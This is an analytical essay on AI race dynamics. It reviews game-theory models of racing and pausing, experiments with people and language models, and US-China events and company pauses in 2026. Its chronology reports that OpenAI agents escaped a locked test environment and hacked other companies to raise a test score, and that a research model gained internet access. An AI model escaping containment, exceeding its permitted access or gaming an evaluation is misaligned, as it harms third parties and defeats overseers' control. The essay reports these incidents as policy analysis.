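At a hazard above 20%, firms that see each other's decisions without delay stop in every equilibrium, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will stop too. But if firms learn of each other's decisions slowly, there is again an equilibrium in which they race until disaster. At a hazard of 25%, this happens once a firm needs more than two and a half years on average to learn that its rival has stopped.

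Faster detection can also do harm if the firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be a "crazy type" that never stops. Better monitoring makes stopping first more attractive, since a sane rival will soon follow. But a firm also loses less by waiting to see whether its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait, neither stops. In one illustration, with a very high hazard, each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is sane. Stopping at once is an equilibrium if detection takes more than about 2.3 periods on average. If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 periods, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below about 0.56 periods, cooperation becomes possible again.

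### A moratorium between states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) examines whether two states might each choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In its model, each state decides once whether to race or pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe brings a loss of *C*.

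Unlike in Armstrong's model, a catastrophe can be much worse than getting nothing. This makes a big difference, because a state may then give up a good chance of winning to avoid it. For two equally capable states, the formulas in the paper give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty about who would win | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low (0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
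| 0.7 | Low (0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | Moderate (0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. If one state is ahead, a world of Subversion can also arise, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2, a winner's advantage of 1 and low uncertainty, this happens if *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

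The word "pause" is misleading, though, because a state that pauses in this model can still win, and its victory carries no risk. States choose between fast, risky development and slower, perfectly safe development, and the slower option is easier to accept than a real moratorium. The model also has only one round, so a state cannot respond if a rival breaks its word.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. It shows that people were worried, but not how much a government would sacrifice to prevent loss of control. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

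### Prizes and shared hazard

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, returns to models in which firms make one choice and cannot change it. According to Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the paper finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In Gan's own model, each additional lab brings its own computing power, so total risk can rise even if each lab slows down.

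Labs in Gan's model choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable throughout a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have, and labs that reach that level earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize.

Gan asks how much risk a month's delay must remove before a lab accepts it. Under a common rule binding all three labs, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for waiting a month for the profits. A lab acting alone counts only its own third of the danger, which raises the required cut to 0.75 points. It would also lose ground in the contest for the prize, which raises the required cut to 8.3 points.

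| Three labs | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing for the prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Acting separately, but no prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If only one lab kept to the common rule's share, its two rivals would slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, one firm's restraint can lead to lasting safety because the other firm sees it and responds from moment to moment, whereas Gan's labs each fix one research share for the whole takeoff period.

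The 18 months and the 75% in the table come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend exactly 50%. The table's numbers are therefore not forecasts, and the model cannot show that real labs hurry because of the prize. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still reduces it to 3.8%, but the contest accounts for 44% of the difference on average rather than 65%. If the full-speed takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, makes labs settle on 50%.

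Gan also found that labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule if each published its discoveries at once, because none could get ahead and each would bear the whole danger of its own research. This result depends on complete and immediate publication. It also leaves out foreign rivals and people who might use the discoveries to cause harm.

### People playing the race

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other person. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. A race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so its expected length was nine rounds.

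A player earned 1 point a round if both played safe and 2 if both played unsafe. If they differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players won 50 each. Winners and tied players could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. Its probability was the share of rounds they had played unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

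The rules give these expected totals for players who always make the same choice over nine rounds:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

A player who is unsafe against a safe rival gets 121.6 before accounting for the risk of a setback, compared with 59 if both are safe, so being unsafe is the better choice against a safe rival until the maximum risk reaches 0.515. If both are unsafe, each gets 68 before accounting for that risk, and a player who switches to safety alone gets only 5.4, so neither gains by switching until the maximum risk reaches 0.921. The only equilibrium is for both players to be unsafe when the maximum risk is below 0.515, and for both to be safe when it is above 0.921. Between the two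 thresholds the game is a stag hunt, in which both outcomes are equilibria.

When players can react to each other, one option is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move. Someone who does this against an always-unsafe rival loses by only half a step and collects 16.6 points, which makes mutual unsafe play unstable when the risk is above about 76%. Among the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han modelled, this one is the only equilibrium at a risk of 90%. At 10% and 60%, the equilibrium strategies start with an unsafe move.

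The researchers had predicted in advance that people would be safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They found no difference. Nor did a separate test of people's willingness to gamble predict who would play unsafe. The stag hunt may be part of the reason, because at both levels an always-safe player does very badly against an always-unsafe one, so people had reason to watch their rival as well as the risk. Unsafe choices were somewhat more common at 10%, a treatment the researchers added later. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the regressions and the discussion agree on this one.)

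The other results come from exploratory analysis. A player's odds of playing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if a rival had just done so. But in the model the researchers had planned in advance, this effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The paper takes its title from falling behind, but the experiment gives weaker evidence that this makes people reckless than that they respond recklessly to a reckless opponent. When both players had just been safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but the result was barely significant, and only in the version of the analysis that also accounted for players' first moves. After making an unsafe choice themselves, players tended to be more likely to make another if they were ahead.

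The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In the formal models a disaster hurts everyone, so a reckless player suffers only part of the harm, and people might take more risks under those conditions.

### Language models playing the race

In August both experimenters joined a larger team that gave the same game to language models. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested seven models in races with two to five players. They first checked the models' understanding of the game with 41 short questions about the rules, the state of the race and the payoffs.

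The models could often recite the rules while losing track of the race or miscalculating the payoff of a choice. Some changed their choices when the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic or relabelled the answers, although the game was the same. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play reacted quite differently to rivals and to being ahead or behind. Adding players had no consistent effect.

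Pham and colleagues limited their conclusions to the models and prompts they tested. They found that the models tended towards more extreme patterns of play than people did. A simulation with language models is therefore a poor substitute for an experiment with people. The results matter more directly if companies or governments let AI systems advise them in a real race, since the advice might depend on the wording of the question.

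### The public is not a player

None of these models includes the effects on the public. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a disaster matters only because it ends the firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they cared about the losses to society. Gan says that the common rule is best for the labs but may not be best for society, because the model doesn't count customers' benefits or other people's losses.

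The omission can reverse the answer. At a hazard of 4% a year, the two firms in the earlier example both prefer racing, and the chance of disaster within ten years is 33%. Together they gain a third of a year's profit by racing. If a disaster also did harm to everyone else equivalent to three years of one firm's profits, racing would do more harm than good overall, unless the public gained enough from faster progress to offset this. A disaster that killed millions of people would do far more harm than that.

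The states in these models don't represent the public either. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each country as a single rational actor, although American leaders, for example, face elections every four years. A government might race because victory would help it stay in power, even if most of its citizens would rather pause. The models also leave out what the winner can then do to people at home, so a safe victory by a dictator counts as a complete success for the dictator's country.

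The models also assume that the players know roughly how dangerous the technology is and how far safety work has progressed. But real firms disagree about both, and a firm that puts the hazard at 4% will race against one that puts it at 12%.

If the public did become a player, it would need to act before a disaster, because the threat of having to pay damages afterwards would not deter firms that the disaster would destroy. A government could limit the firms' speed, or charge them for the risk while they were taking it. In the example, if the hazard were 4% a year, a charge that cost racing firms as much as one extra percentage point of hazard would be enough to reach the lower cutoff, where pacing becomes possible. Above that point, the firms would still have to trust each other.

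## What AI companies and governments have done, 2017 to December 2026

Unlike the firms and states in these models, real companies and governments first had to decide whether they were in a race, and with whom. In 2017, many American executives and officials began to describe AI as a race with China.

### How AI became a race

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies cited the threat from China when they spoke to the government. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks), and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that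 the claim about China was only a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition could put American companies behind Chinese ones.

Companies also worried about racing each other. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it if that rival came close to building AGI first. In 2023, Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine to challenge Google, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "the race starts today".

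US administrations have disagreed about what winning the AI race would mean. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips from October 2022, and some of its officials came to believe that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said that winning means the world runs on American technology. Selling chips to China could help America win by Sacks's definition but lose the race to AGI. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, members of both parties still supported keeping America's lead, according to *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026).

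It is less clear that China has been running the same race. Transformer notes that the government's main AI strategy focuses on using AI across the economy and never mentions AGI, and that Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba do want to build AGI, but Chinese companies have far less money to spend on it. This is reasonable evidence of China's public priorities, but weaker evidence of any secret ones. The article also draws on research co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has criticised talk of an AI race from the start.

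*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of running or winning one. A real race could lead developers to neglect safety and could make conflict more likely. But talking about a race could do harm even if there wasn't one, because a government that hears its rival is racing has a reason to hurry. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, saw a small example at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after the American government published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this declaration made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

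### One game, two names

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross tested how a game's name affects cooperation in *The Name of the Game* (2004). Stanford students played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money. The researchers told half of them it was called the "Wall Street Game" and the other half it was called the "Community Game". About a third of the Wall Street players cooperated in the first round, compared with about two-thirds of the Community players. Israeli pilots responded in much the same way. People who knew the players could not predict who would cooperate, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the name.

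The Stanford experiment had only 48 players, and later results are mixed. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists 11 experiments that gave the game a name. In the second-largest, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues had 448 people play once, and the Community name raised cooperation by 18.5 percentage points. Several others found no clear effect, and in one with 52 players, cooperation was slightly lower under the Community name. In *Gender differences in social framing effects* (2013), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues ran another prisoner's dilemma experiment and found that women responded strongly to the name and men did not.

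Ellingsen's group also found that the game's name stopped mattering when one player chose after seeing what the other had done. This suggests that the name changes what people expect of each other rather than what they want. Expectations alone can decide a stag hunt. In the stag hunt between states A and B, A should share only if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that B will share. If talk of a race lowers A's estimate from 75% to 60%, A should race, even though the technology hasn't changed.

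How far this applies to states is uncertain. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* cites a 1974 experiment in which people cooperated more when the researchers called the game "international negotiations" instead of "economic bargaining", but the players were not diplomats. A student in a laboratory knows almost nothing about the other player beyond what the game's name suggests. Governments have spies, satellites and decades of experience of each other, and each chooses its own words. I expect a name to matter most where a government knows least about a rival, such as inside the rival's AI laboratory, and very little once the government has seen what the rival is building.

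### Arguments for winning, sabotage and restraint

People who want the United States to win the race argue that smarter-than-human AI could let one country dominate the others permanently. They add that holding back would not make the technology safe, because a less careful or more oppressive government would build it instead. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that democracies advance quickly together, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and then offer the benefits of AI to countries that join them. A lead might also improve safety, because in the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions without being overtaken.

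That defence works only if the leader uses its lead for safety work, which an American company may be unable to do. Amodei himself estimates that the leading American companies are within a few months of each other, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that used the whole national lead for safety work would fall behind its American competitors long before China caught up. The United States could therefore use its lead for safety only if its companies slowed down together.

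An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues against racing even if the two countries are level, because a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is. In the same model, two teams that know they are equal take no precautions at all, which gives this argument some support.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that a race to superintelligence defeats itself. If the technology would give one state a decisive military advantage, its rivals have a strong reason to attack before it is ready. The winner would then have to keep control of an AI it had built in a hurry, and whoever commanded that AI could escape democratic checks at home. If a state had a 70% chance of avoiding each danger, it would have only a 34% chance of avoiding all three. A dictator would probably not count the last one as a danger, which would raise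 his chance to 49%. The argument is therefore least persuasive to dictatorships, which are the governments its readers are most likely to fear. Katzke and Futerman think states would prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to, which makes the contest a stag hunt.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence in which a state that bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. Schmidt and Wang had helped to popularise the idea of an AI race. Schmidt chaired a national commission that warned in 2021 of China's progress, and Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

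Suppose a bid for dominance requires giving up 20 units of value and yields 100 if it succeeds. The bid is worth making unless rivals have at least an 80% chance of stopping it. To stop it, they would have to notice the project in time, find the right computers and be willing to risk war. Nuclear deterrence became more stable when each side had missiles that the other could not destroy, but deterrence by sabotage requires the AI project to stay vulnerable. A state that feared sabotage would have good reason to hide its project or put it underground. Israel risked little by bombing Iraqi and Syrian reactors, but China and the United States could each retaliate with great force if the other sabotaged its project.

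Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. But a state can choose only its own restraint. The claim therefore fails in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and in a stag hunt it holds only for a state that is confident enough that its rival will also show restraint. The claim is strongest if governments think a catastrophe would be so bad that restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. An article in Fortune (2026) argues for the stag hunt model, partly because both countries gain from preventing mistakes such as overestimating the other's threat.

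Gina Raimondo, who oversaw the chip restrictions as Biden's commerce secretary, wrote in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026) that America should beat China on the technology while working with it on the risks. Two weeks later, she told a conference in New Delhi that she was not proposing to slow AI down, the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported. The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated while competing when they set up a hotline during their arms race. Countries can warn each other about accidents while they race, but a limit on speed is much harder to combine with racing because each side would wonder whether the limit leaves it behind.

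*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) predicts that China will refuse any deal that would keep it permanently in second place. Japan's resentment of its smaller share of battleships under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty supports this prediction. The paper recommends that the United States threaten trade restrictions to obtain a mutual deal. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and brakes that each side could enforce. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AGI and suggests alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

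### July to December 2026

In June, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a global pause or slowdown. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

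A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, some from senior executives, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories wrote that competitive pressure kept any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. As Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

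On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

On 12 September Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. AI researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic a few days earlier and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei within hours. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

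On 20 September, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused this work until 1 October.

Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House that month and agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the two governments would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan did not commit them to slowing development.

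The presidents met again in Shenzhen the following week. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said AI must remain under human control. Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

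On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He also proposed laws requiring outside testing and a limit on how fast companies may use AI to build better AI, but still opposed a general pause.

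The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Much of the difference is probably because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued in the meantime. Writing for the group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. The group therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Under its proposal, if China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

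### Does restraint protect the leading companies?

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The worry is reasonable because testing could take a much larger share of a small company's revenue. If testing costs $50 million a year, it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. A speed limit could also keep companies in their current ranking, much as England's licensing laws protected the printers who already had presses.

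Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the suspicion that Amodei's warnings are meant to protect Anthropic's market position, and believes he feels obliged to describe what is coming. Ojha may be right about his motives, but sincere people can also propose rules that help their own company. A better reply to the suspicion is that lawmakers could apply the rules only to the few companies training the most capable models, which would spare small competitors. Each of Anthropic's proposals still needs checking. Willison (2026) notes that the company denied ever advocating a ban on downloadable models but wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which would hamper competitors that are catching up.

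Companies can profit just as much from talk of a race. Transformer reports that Wang's company, Scale AI, won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, while it was urging the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Both sides include companies that stand to gain, so self-interest is a poor guide to which side is right.

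### What the pauses cost

| Act in 2026 | Cost to those who acted | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Little | The text and signatures |
| OpenAI's pauses | Lost training time | OpenAI's own account |
| Amodei's call in September, and its backers | Little | Their public statements |
| US–China alert system and talks | Little | Officials' descriptions |
| Anthropic's delay | At least six weeks of pretraining | Anthropic's own account |

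A company can say "I agree" whether or not it intends to slow down, so competitors learn little from the statement. They can learn more from a delay. Suppose a six-week delay would cost $1 billion to a company that wants a slower race and $3 billion to one determined to win, and that a reputation for restraint is worth $2 billion to either. Only the first company would delay. But if Anthropic's delay held back its research by just a few days, it may have cost little enough that a company determined to win would have delayed too. The delay probably hurt Anthropic's business more than its research, because its next model will reach customers later.

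By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused for weeks at a time, which weakens the consensus Axios reported in July that no laboratory could "pull the brake alone". OpenAI said it was responding to security failures, and Anthropic said it was following its own standards. Neither stopped because a competitor had, so each company thought its pause was a worthwhile precaution by itself. The pauses are not evidence that the companies can sustain an agreement, or that either would hold back for a year while the other caught up.

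Competitors also have to rely on the companies' own statements about how much work they stopped. Outside inspectors could check whether a large training run was under way, but smaller experiments would be harder to detect, so a company could secretly gain a lead during a pause, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The evidence for restraint between governments is even weaker. An alert system would be useful if it stopped one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but both could use one while developing AI as fast as they can. The agreement on military decisions would restrict what they do with AI, but the only evidence for it is Bessent's word. Neither government has publicly accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI, and inspectors can't verify a limit until one exists.
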